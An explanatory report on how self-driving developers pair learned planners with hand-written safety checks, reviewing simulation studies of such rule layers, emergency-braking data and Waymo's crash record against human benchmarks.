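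Mobileye, where RSS originated, has considered what a car should do when its subsystems disagree. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* covers a 2025 talk by its chief executive, Amnon Shashua. A car with cameras, radar and lidar could brake whenever any of the three triggers braking, but this triples the chance of unnecessary braking. If each sensor wrongly triggers braking in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999³, which is almost exactly 3 in 10,000.

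A two-out-of-three vote would produce far fewer false alarms, but voting works best for yes-or-no questions. If one subsystem plans to pass a parked van on the left, another plans to pass on the right and the third plans to wait, there is no majority.

Mobileye calls its arrangement Primary, Guardian, Fallback. The primary system makes a plan, the guardian checks it, and the fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. This design should let the car act on a bad plan only if at least two of the three parts fail. Either the primary and the guardian are both wrong, or the fallback is wrong after the guardian rejects the primary's plan. If each part fails independently in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, the combined failure rate is about 3 in 100 million.

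That figure depends heavily on the primary and the guardian failing independently. Suppose something such as low sun makes both fail together in one decision in a million. That cause alone would produce more than thirty times as many failures as all the independent combinations. The same reasoning applies to Waymo's validation layer and Zoox's collision checker, so the source of a checker's data matters at least as much as who or what wrote its rules.

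Mobileye calls its system "Compound AI", meaning several specialised components instead of one large model. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, and says RSS encodes "core safety principles that don't need to be learned". Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists a learned driving policy next to "mathematical safety models". Neither document specifies whether RSS rejects finished plans or limits the policy's options beforehand. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the company is also developing a slower layer, above the one that computes trajectories, to reason about context. This resembles Waymo's division between fast and slow components.

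### Rules that rely on the main model's description of the scene

General Motors also uses the name Compound AI, but for a more tightly integrated design. Pratik Agarwal, who directs the company's work on onboard autonomy, accepts in *Compound AI* (2026) that constraining an end-to-end model with simple guardrails makes it safer. But Agarwal argues that the model is still hard to inspect and validate, and still needs a great deal of data to perform well.

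GM's solution is a model that outputs tracked objects and a map that people can read, as well as a trajectory. Its encoders turn sensor data into a shared internal representation, which perception decoders turn into the objects and map. The trajectory generator receives both the internal representation and the decoders' output. Guardrails then act directly on the trajectory and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal calls them "analytical", which suggests formulas written by engineers, though the post doesn't include any formulas.

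GM can apply hand-written requirements at two points in this design. During training, it can use the decoded objects and map to penalise trajectories that hit something or cross a boundary. On the road, the guardrails can block any bad trajectories that the network still proposes.

The guardrails can use the same perception decoders as the trajectory generator, and both depend on the shared encoders, so if the encoders miss a cyclist, both may miss the cyclist. GM could add an independent sensor check, as Zoox has, but Agarwal doesn't mention one. GM also intends to base its whole range on this system, from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars. An improvement would then benefit every product, but a flaw in the shared encoders could presumably affect them all.

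Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, applies its rules when the system chooses between possible plans. Aurora (2026) announced in February that it was expanding its driverless network to ten routes with a new software release. Its main explanations of the architecture date from 2024, so some details may have changed.

*AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes a "proposer-ranker" design for a self-driving lorry. Many times a second, the proposer generates a set of possible behaviours, the ranker scores them, and the lorry follows the highest-scoring one. The proposer can guarantee some requirements by leaving out behaviours that violate them, such as trajectories the lorry couldn't physically drive. The ranker enforces more complicated requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another.

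Aurora mostly learns the scores from recordings of expert drivers. It uses a model in which the probability of a trajectory depends on its reward, a number for how good it is in the circumstances:

P(trajectory) = exp(reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all the proposals

Training adjusts the reward function until the trajectories the experts chose become the most probable. Suppose a lorry approaching slow traffic has three proposals. Braking has a reward of 2, changing lanes has 1, and driving onto the verge has −1. The formula gives them probabilities of about 70, 26 and 4 per cent, so the lorry brakes.

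This works as long as the rewards are sensible, which is hard to ensure in situations that experts have rarely or never met. Bagnell's examples are traffic coming the wrong way down an interstate and drivers running red lights. There the learned rewards could be badly wrong, and the ranker might give driving onto the verge the highest score. Aurora therefore adds "invariants", hand-designed conditions that must always hold, such as not leaving the roadway. Bagnell doesn't specify whether the ranker deletes a proposal that violates an invariant or gives it a prohibitive penalty, but either way a bad learned score shouldn't be enough to send the lorry off the road.

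Invariants also cover clear-cut traffic law, such as stopping at red lights. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2024), gives this example in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* and points out that developers of language models have no equivalent of the Texas traffic code to work from. But Bagnell stresses that software can apply a rule about the roadway only if it represents the roadway as something distinct. Waymo and GM keep readable objects and maps inside their learned systems for much the same reason.

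### The case for fewer hand-written rules

Tesla and Wayve want to rely more on learning. Ashok Elluswamy says in Understanding AI that Tesla used to prefer explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Around 2023, the company replaced its old code with an end-to-end architecture. The human values that Tesla found hard to codify presumably include trade-offs such as how far to move into the next lane to give a cyclist more room, where a programmer would have to choose a distance and keep adding exceptions.

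Wayve trains one foundation model for the whole driving task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Both companies also believe in the "bitter lesson," AI researchers' observation that simple methods with more data and computing power often beat carefully engineered ones. On this view, a hand-designed interface between perception and planning may help at first but later limits what the system can learn.

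Their competitors agree with much of this, and nobody in the dispute defends a car that drives entirely by hand-written rules. Waymo criticises "brittle human priors" and says that a large collection of specialised modules turns into unmaintainable "spaghetti". Urmson doesn't think any simple set of logical statements can settle whether to take a tight gap on a freeway when the exit is coming up.

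The developers disagree about how much structure a learned system should keep. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single monolithic model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. One of Waymo's reasons is testing. If engineers know what was in a scene, they can check whether the sensor fusion module found all of it, but they can't run that check on a network that outputs only a trajectory. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov was more cautious and said there was no consensus yet on whether the model should have one component or several.

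Urmson predicted in 2024 that systems sold as end-to-end would turn out not to be fully end-to-end. He expected developers to have to add code to correct the network's output for each bad habit it had copied from human drivers, such as rolling through stop signs. Urmson runs a competing company, so his prediction deserves some caution.

There is little public evidence on Urmson's prediction about hand-written patches. Wayve's diagram of its architecture includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. In 2024 Wayve described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that can take in data from additional sensors and whose internal representations Wayve improves with simulation. That sounds like another learned component, so it doesn't confirm the prediction, though it does suggest that Wayve wants something besides one undivided model. Elluswamy's remarks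 don't make clear whether Tesla still applies any hand-written limits to its network's output.

The case for learning seems strongest where driving calls for judgement, and weakest for requirements with few exceptions, such as stopping at red lights. Bagnell objects that learning what engineers could simply design in is slow, expensive and prone to error, and that objection is hard to answer for such requirements. Stopping for school buses falls in between, because the law is short but it is difficult to recognise when it applies. In these accounts, no company compares the same system with and without its rules. Crash rates alone can't show what the rules contribute, because the fleets differ in much more than their architecture.

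In the table below, "not stated" means the documents discussed above don't cover the point. The company may still have built the part in question.

| Developer | What proposes the plan | What checks it | Is the checker coded or learned? | Fallback | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Model trained end to end, with readable objects and road layout | Separate validation layer | "AI-based", with hard limits; the mix is not stated | Not stated | The checker's inputs and how often it rejects a plan |
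| Zoox | Main AI stack | Collision checker with its own perception | Probably both, judging by the 2024 advert | Checker intervenes; remote staff can suggest a route | What the intervention consists of |
| NVIDIA | End-to-end stack running Alpamayo | Policy and safety evaluator, plus rule-based safety functions | Safety functions coded; evaluator not stated | Classical stack, then the driver or a safe stop | How the evaluator measures confidence |
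| GM | Learned trajectory generator | Guardrails on physics, drivable space and margins | Apparently coded | Not stated | What follows a rejection |
| Mobileye | Learned driving policy | Guardian system and RSS | RSS coded; guardian not stated | Separate fallback system | Whether RSS vetoes plans or limits them in advance |
| Aurora (2024 design) | Proposer that generates many options | Ranker with invariants | Mostly learned; invariants coded | Not stated | Whether another checker follows the ranker |
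| Wayve | One foundation model | "Safety expert sub-system" | Possibly learned | Not stated | How the sub-system works |
| Tesla | End-to-end network | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Whether any hand-written check remains |

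## How much safer does a rule layer make a learned planner in controlled tests?

The simplest way to measure what a rule layer contributes is to run a learned planner over the same routes with the layer on and with it off. In several such comparisons in simulation, the layer prevented between 17 and 100 per cent of collisions. With the layer on, the cars often drove more cautiously or stopped more, and in one test none finished the route.

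### A learned planner with a simple fallback

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (*SafetyNet*, 2021) ran an early test of this kind at Toyota's self-driving division. They trained a planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, then put a small hand-written layer behind it. The layer checked whether the car could physically follow each planned trajectory, whether the trajectory obeyed traffic rules such as stopping at red lights, and whether it came too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If a plan failed, the layer generated simple alternatives, such as keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. Of the alternatives that passed the same checks, it chose the one closest to the network's plan.

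In a simulation based on another 80 hours of recorded driving, the planner alone had 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles. Adding the fallback layer cut that by 95 per cent, to 4.6. Close calls fell by 40 per cent and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent. But "passiveness", in which the car falls behind the human driver's recorded position and travels much more slowly, rose by 29.5 per cent.

Without the rule layer, the learned planner crashed every 11 miles, so it had a lot of room to improve. Even planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving had few collisions with the layer on, which suggests that safety depended mostly on the rules. There was still about one collision every 217 miles, though the researchers counted any gap under 5 centimetres as a collision.

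The simulated traffic also came from the recorded output of the car's perception software. If that software missed a pedestrian on the original drive, the pedestrian was presumably missing from the simulation too, so the test provides little evidence about perception errors.

Vitelli and colleagues then drove the system for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. They didn't repeat the drive without the rule layer, so the test doesn't show how many crashes the rules prevented. At the simulated rate, 150 miles would produce 0.7 collisions on average, so even a drive of that length without a collision would be weak evidence of safety.

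One failure in simulation involved a gap in the rules. The network had let the car drift close to the centerline, which no rule prohibited. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, it was too late for the fallback to restore a comfortable distance.

### Hand-written planners on nuPlan

Since simple rules can repair so many of a network's plans, a hand-written planner might be able to do the whole job. The best-known comparison of hand-written and learned planners uses nuPlan, a benchmark that turns recorded drives into simulations. Its usual test set has 1,118 scenarios, each scored from 0 to 100, according to *Mosaic* (2026), which combines the two kinds of planner. Progress and comfort raise the score, but a serious safety violation reduces it to zero.

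*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that an early version of its planner, PDM-Hybrid, finished first out of 25 teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by the challenge's organisers, describes the planner as "mostly rule-based", with a learned component that refines the result. The next three teams all combined a learned model with another method, such as an optimiser or a collision check. The organisers concluded that learned planners needed this extra processing to do well in closed-loop tests, where each decision affects what the planner faces next.

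Open-loop tests gave a very different result: PDM-Closed, the hand-written part of the winner, scored 42. These tests only compare a plan with what the human driver did, so the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes. Guan and colleagues warn that such scores are limited evidence of safe driving, and the 2023 results support that warning.

By 2026 learned planners had caught up on one version of the closed-loop test but not the other. These are the scores that *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) gives for the usual test set:

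| Planner | Other cars replay their recorded paths | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written, 2023) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| Flow Planner (learned) | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| Intent2Drive (2026, also considers passengers' wishes) | 93.0 | 84.1 |

Intent2Drive is very slightly ahead when the other cars replay their recorded movements, but PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner from 2023, still leads by eight points when they react to the planner's car. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that a newer hand-written planner beats both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids.

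*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* points out that PDM-Closed chooses between possible paths using a copy of the benchmark's scoring formula. PDM-Closed would not have that advantage on a road. In the same paper, a textbook planner that used its own criteria scored 90.0 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, about the same as the learned planners.

The results also suggest that learned planners gain a lot from hand-written refinement. On a harder set of scenarios with reacting traffic, Diffusion Planner scores 69.2 alone in *G2DP* (2026), a paper on another learned planner. It scores above 79.3 with refinement in *Old-School Planners*, so refinement seems to add at least ten points. GameFormer, a learned planner that normally includes a refinement step, scores only 13.3 without that step on the usual test set, according to *G2DP*. *Learning from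 Mistakes* (2026) excludes planners that rely heavily on such steps from its comparison because their scores make it hard to tell how good the learned part is.

But nuPlan gives the planners a map and the positions of surrounding objects, and treats both as correct. This greatly helps hand-written rules, because a rule about pedestrians is fairly easy to apply when the software is given every pedestrian's position. The benchmark is good evidence that hand-written logic can choose a sensible path from correct information, but much weaker evidence about rules that depend on a car's own cameras.

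### Stopping is only half the job

In *Synergistic Simplex*, a lidar-based safety layer prevented every collision but also kept the car from finishing its route. The researchers placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in CARLA, a driving simulator. They made the learned system ignore it by replaying the commands the system had given on an empty road. Without the safety layer, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With it, the car braked to a full stop before the obstacle every time, and the run ended there.

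The collision result was almost certain in advance, because the injected fault guaranteed a crash without the rule layer and the researchers had designed the layer for this kind of fault, with a stationary obstacle and working sensors. The test is useful for confirming that the override works, but it can't show how often a real network would miss such an obstacle or how the car would get moving again.

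A second experiment measured the effect of false alarms. The obstacle was in the next lane, close to the car's path but not blocking it. The learned system finished all ten runs on its own. With the original safety layer, which did not distinguish between lanes, the car finished only one run in ten. When the layer could use the network's lane detection, the car finished seven.

That is a large improvement, but it makes the layer less independent of the network. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane lines, the layer may treat an obstacle straight ahead as harmless. The safety guarantee provably holds when only obstacle detection fails, but the design allows a somewhat higher risk when both fail.

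In a separate nuPlan test, the layer sent the planner the missed obstacle's location before braking, so that the planner had a chance to respond. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. This approach worked only when the planner began to change lanes early enough.

*AutoAgent0* provides more realistic evidence because its learned planners make their own mistakes. The researchers tested them on Fail2Drive, a set of CARLA routes with unusual hazards, and added the parts of their safety system one at a time. For a planner called SparseDriveV2, the results were as follows:

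| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With a rule-based check on each plan | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better perception for the check | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With a way to find another path (full system) | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Full system with perfect perception | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The rule-based check alone prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded. A car that brakes for a blocked lane avoids a crash, but it runs out of time if it can't find a way round. Better perception helped with both problems by finding hazards the check would have missed and removing false detections that made the car stop.

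In the full system, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing the obstacle, and the rules check the resulting path. This system succeeded on more routes than the version that only braked, but collisions nearly tripled. The model took a median of almost five seconds to answer, which may be acceptable for a car waiting behind a blockage but not for one approaching a hazard at speed. On a second benchmark, the ride comfort score also fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

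The benefit depended heavily on how good the planner was. Across all routes, the full system raised the success rate of UniAD, the weakest of the three planners tested, from 32 to 69 per cent. It barely changed the success rate of BridgeDrive, the strongest, on familiar kinds of route (from 95.0 to 95.3 per cent), but raised it from 75.0 to 85.3 per cent on unfamiliar ones. A rule layer's success with a weak planner, such as the one in SafetyNet, is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help a good one.

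In the same paper, some older monitors made overall performance worse. On 160 routes, adding an RSS monitor lowered SparseDriveV2's success rate from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent, and a monitor that braked when the planner seemed uncertain lowered it to 46.3. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RSS, which could request braking but not impose it.

The number of collisions can also change easily with how strongly the planner is set to favour progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tests a layer that adjusts a learned planner's path and controls how the car follows it. Over 220 routes, collisions fell by 17 per cent, from 117 to 97. Because the cars also got further, collisions per kilometre fell by more, 31 per cent, from 8.19 to 5.62.

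On the first 36 routes, the full system had 10 collisions and completed 22 routes. Without the part that rewards progress, it had 2 collisions and completed 15 routes. A developer could therefore advertise a much larger safety improvement by making the car more timid, so a collision figure means little without a measure of progress.

### Plans that avoid collisions but break other limits

Most of these layers check mainly for collisions, but a plan can be safe in traffic and still be wrong. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this kind of error on a simulated highway. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and finish within a fuel budget. The researchers inserted faulty high-level commands that made it skip a checkpoint, approach or enter a restricted zone, or waste fuel.

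In a pilot with 36 runs per version, a learned controller completed 28 per cent of its missions. With an ordinary Simplex shield, which watched for danger in traffic, it completed 25 per cent, and the shield detected none of the faulty commands. Tsai and Hariri then added a monitor that predicts the effect of each command over the next few steps and rejects any command that would break one of the mission's limits. The monitor detected 89 per cent of the faults, and the completion rate rose to 75 per cent. With so few runs, each completion rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, but the improvement is much too large to be chance.

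The main test used a hand-written planner and ran each version 108 times. Success rose from 44 to 73 per cent, and the ordinary shields again detected nothing. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule, detected 41 per cent of the faults but left the success rate at 44 per cent. It usually detected them too late to save the mission, which is why Simplex switches while recovery is still possible.

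The researchers chose the faults and wrote the monitor that looks for them. All three kinds of fault broke limits that the new monitor checked and the ordinary shield didn't, so the shield was bound to score zero. The size of the improvement is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle faults that nobody had anticipated. But the experiment shows that a layer protects only against what its rules cover.

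The monitor also needed a better fallback. The fallback activated in all 30 of the monitor's failed missions but did not save them, and 24 of those missions included a failure of basic driving safety. On drives without faults, the monitor rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of good commands, depending on how far ahead it checked.

### Warnings based on imperfect perception

The tests so far mostly gave the checker accurate information, or at least better information than a car would have. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) ran Apollo, a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, on simulated sensor data. They gave the rule-based monitors the vehicle positions and speeds that Apollo's perception software reported, including its errors.

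The table shows the share of dangerous moments each monitor caught when it raised false alarms in 5 per cent of safe moments, or about three seconds in every minute of safe driving. Using the same false-alarm rate for every monitor makes it fair to compare strict monitors with lenient ones. A moment counted as dangerous if a collision followed within three seconds.

| Monitor | Car cutting in on a highway | Intersection without a protected turn |
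|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (rule) | 23% | 22% |
| RSS (rule) | 32% | 27% |
| SelfOracle (learned, uses camera images) | 31% | 53% |
| FusionMonitor (learned, uses Apollo's internal signals) | 47% | 76% |

At a stricter limit of 1 per cent, RSS caught about a tenth of the dangerous moments in each of the two scenarios, while FusionMonitor caught 18 per cent in one and 54 per cent in the other. FusionMonitor also warned earlier, on average 2.3 to 2.5 seconds before the crash, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 seconds for the time-to-collision rule. At 20 metres per second, the extra second or so gives the car more than 20 extra metres to brake.

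These are poor results for the rules, but the test favoured the learned monitor. Cheng and colleagues trained FusionMonitor on crashes in the same two types of scenario they tested it on, and it may do much worse in others. RSS is meant to keep a safe distance from the beginning, not to predict crashes in the next three seconds, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been justified warnings about risky positions that happened to end well. Even FusionMonitor was wrong in about four in five of its highway alarms. The experiment tested only warnings, so nobody knows how many crashes any of these monitors would have prevented or caused if connected to a brake.

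*Drive the Thoughts* found a similar gap between rules and learned monitors. One rule raised an alarm if the car could reach another road user within two seconds. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe plans and raised 33 false alarms. Some learned monitors compared each plan with the driving model's written reasoning, and the best of these flagged 7 unsafe plans and raised 18 false alarms. The researchers also selected 15 other unsafe plans from hazardous scenes. The rule flagged 4 of them, and the learned monitors with lane information flagged between 7 and 10.

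However, the researchers tested these monitors only on plans whose written reasoning people had judged to be sound. This excluded 50 of the original 150 plans, including 8 of the 17 unsafe ones. A monitor of this kind would need some other way to detect wrong reasoning.

### Automatic emergency braking on real roads

In most of these simulations nobody is driving close behind, so an unnecessary stop may delay the car but can't cause a rear-end crash. The researchers also fill the routes with hazards, so their collision rates can't be converted into rates on ordinary roads. Automatic emergency braking provides evidence without these problems, though it overrides a human driver instead of a learned planner. If its sensors detect that a collision looks imminent and the driver hasn't braked hard enough, the car brakes by itself. Many cars have the system and many older ones don't, so researchers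 can compare their crashes.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, published a comparison in January 2025 covering about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and about 21 million police-reported crashes. Automatic braking reduced crashes in which a car ran into the vehicle ahead by about half, from 46 per cent in the oldest models to 52 per cent in the newest. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a vehicle by only about 9 per cent.

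This is good evidence that a simple override can prevent many crashes in real traffic with real sensors. A learned planner may not benefit as much. Human drivers often crash because they are looking away, while a radar or camera keeps working. A learned planner doesn't get distracted, and a checker that shares its perception may miss the same hazards. The 9 per cent figure also suggests that an override is much less useful when the hazard is hard to detect.

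There is much less evidence on false braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda cars after 278 complaints that the cars had braked with nothing in the way, and in April 2024 it widened the inquiry to about 3 million vehicles. Complaints can show that a problem exists but not how often it happens, because many drivers never report false braking and some may misjudge what caused it.

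The crash comparison doesn't fill this gap because it counts only crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. If a car with automatic braking stops for no reason and is hit from behind, the crash doesn't count against it. NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic braking tests for false alarms in only two situations, driving over a steel plate in the road and driving between two parked cars.

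## What does the crash record of driverless cars prove?

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. It isn't yet enough to show the same about deaths, and it can't show how much of the improvement comes from hand-coded rules.

Waymo's public safety data covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. It includes crashes regardless of who caused them.

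| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates mean Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,024. The result for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes, about 3 against an expected 58. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, allowing for chance alone.

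### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Human drivers often settle minor collisions without calling the police, while robotaxi companies have to report many of theirs to NHTSA. Comparing the totals would make robotaxis look much worse than they are. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, which are more likely to appear in both sets of records.

To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

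They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts only its own cars and their miles, so the second figure is the fair comparison. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using the first would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.

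The next step is to adjust for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix would average 5. A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles is then 60 per cent below the adjusted human average, compared with 33 per cent below the unadjusted one. Waymo makes this adjustment using many small map areas, but it can't adjust for time of day because its data on human mileage comes only as annual averages.

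The injury benchmark also includes a correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 per cent of injury crashes. The correction divides the police-reported count by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without it, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent, which is still large, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on it.

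Results for single cities depend much more on the benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The reported reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, mostly because the estimates for human drivers differ.

### How the result has changed since 2023

The first large comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks covered 7.1 million miles. Waymo (2023) announced 85 per cent fewer injury crashes and 57 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. The published version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), reported slightly smaller reductions of 80 and 55 per cent. Most of the same researchers worked on *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*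 (2025), which extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles, adjusted the benchmark for location and divided crashes into eleven types. Both papers passed peer review, though the researchers work with Waymo.

The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed in later updates. It was 82 per cent both in Waymo's 170-million-mile update and in June, when Waymo (2026) reported on 220 million miles. Over the same updates, the reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92 to 94 per cent, and it has since reached 95. Each update includes all the earlier miles, so these aren't independent confirmations. But the mileage is now 38 times that of the first study, so the early result is very unlikely to have been luck.

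The results by crash type are more informative than the totals. In the latest data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below the benchmark, at 88 instead of 169. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report to the federal database, and finds differences in the same direction for intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

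A robotaxi can do little to prevent some rear-end crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But false braking can also cause rear-end crashes, so Waymo's smaller reduction in these crashes doesn't rule out false braking.

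### Outside checks and objections

The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. IIHS researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged that only 22 per cent would have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. They also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own estimate.

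The 68 per cent figure depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. If they had counted 96 crashes instead of 64, the reduction would have been 52 per cent. The study also isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage, and Waymo's safety page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. Still, the researchers sorted the crashes themselves and published less favourable results for individual cities. Waymo's crash rate was only 35 per cent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

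Hughes (*IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, 2026) objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS largely agrees and says the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. These problems are a good reason to distrust small differences, but sorting errors would have to be very large to explain a finding of 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

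Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars. Waymo replies that it is comparing itself with driving as it is now, which is reasonable but doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

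Robotaxis also sometimes drive with nobody inside to injure, but that doesn't seem to explain the fall in injury crashes. Waymo says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 per cent.

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Limiting the comparison to human drivers in the same areas makes it fairer, but it can't show how the cars would perform on a rural road or in snow.

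The crash data also leaves out some of the harm a rule layer could do. To match police records, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash doesn't count. Illegally passing a school bus doesn't count either, unless it ends in a collision.

### What the miles can show about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles is a small sample. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−rm). Ruling out the rate *r* with 95 per cent confidence means getting this chance down to 5 per cent. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, *rm* has to be about 3, which gives the rule:

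miles needed with no deaths ≈ 3 / r

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the latest American rate, for the first half of 2026, at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the fleet would need about 294 million miles without a death. At the 2025 rate of 1.10, reported in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, it would need about 273 million. Waymo's total is slightly below both. Even if Waymo's record were perfect, a fleet only as safe as the national average would have a 6 per cent chance of matching it by luck.

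This would only show that the fleet's death rate was below average. Showing that it was at most half the average would take twice as many miles, about 588 million.

Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a January 2025 pile-up in San Francisco in which one person died and an empty, stopped Waymo was among the cars hit. One fatal event raises the miles needed from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or 465 million, and two raise them to about 6.3/r, or 617 million.

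Leaving out crashes in which the robotaxi was standing still would bias the comparison, because the human benchmark includes drivers who were hit while waiting in traffic. In another case, from August 2026, Dallas police said that a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That case falls outside the cities and dates in Waymo's data. With so few events, one or two cases like these can greatly change the estimated rate, even though they show almost nothing about how well the software drives.

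The national rate is also a poor match for a robotaxi fleet. It counts people killed, not vehicles involved, and it includes freeways, country roads, motorcycles and lorries. If the right rate for Waymo's streets were half as high, the miles needed would double. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to publish a separate result for fatalities.

The evidence for a lower death rate is indirect and comes from two sources. The first is the 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths. This makes a lower death rate likely, because severe injuries and deaths often come from the same kinds of crash. It doesn't prove one, since a rare fault could cause a few very deadly crashes. The second is a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which Waymo's software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the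 conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation covers only situations that human drivers got into, so it can't reveal new kinds of mistake by the software.

The 271 million miles also come from many software releases. Older miles are evidence about the current release only if it is at least as safe as the ones before it. Waymo is unlikely to leave a release unchanged long enough to collect 294 million miles, which would take around 17 months at its recent pace of about 4 million a week.

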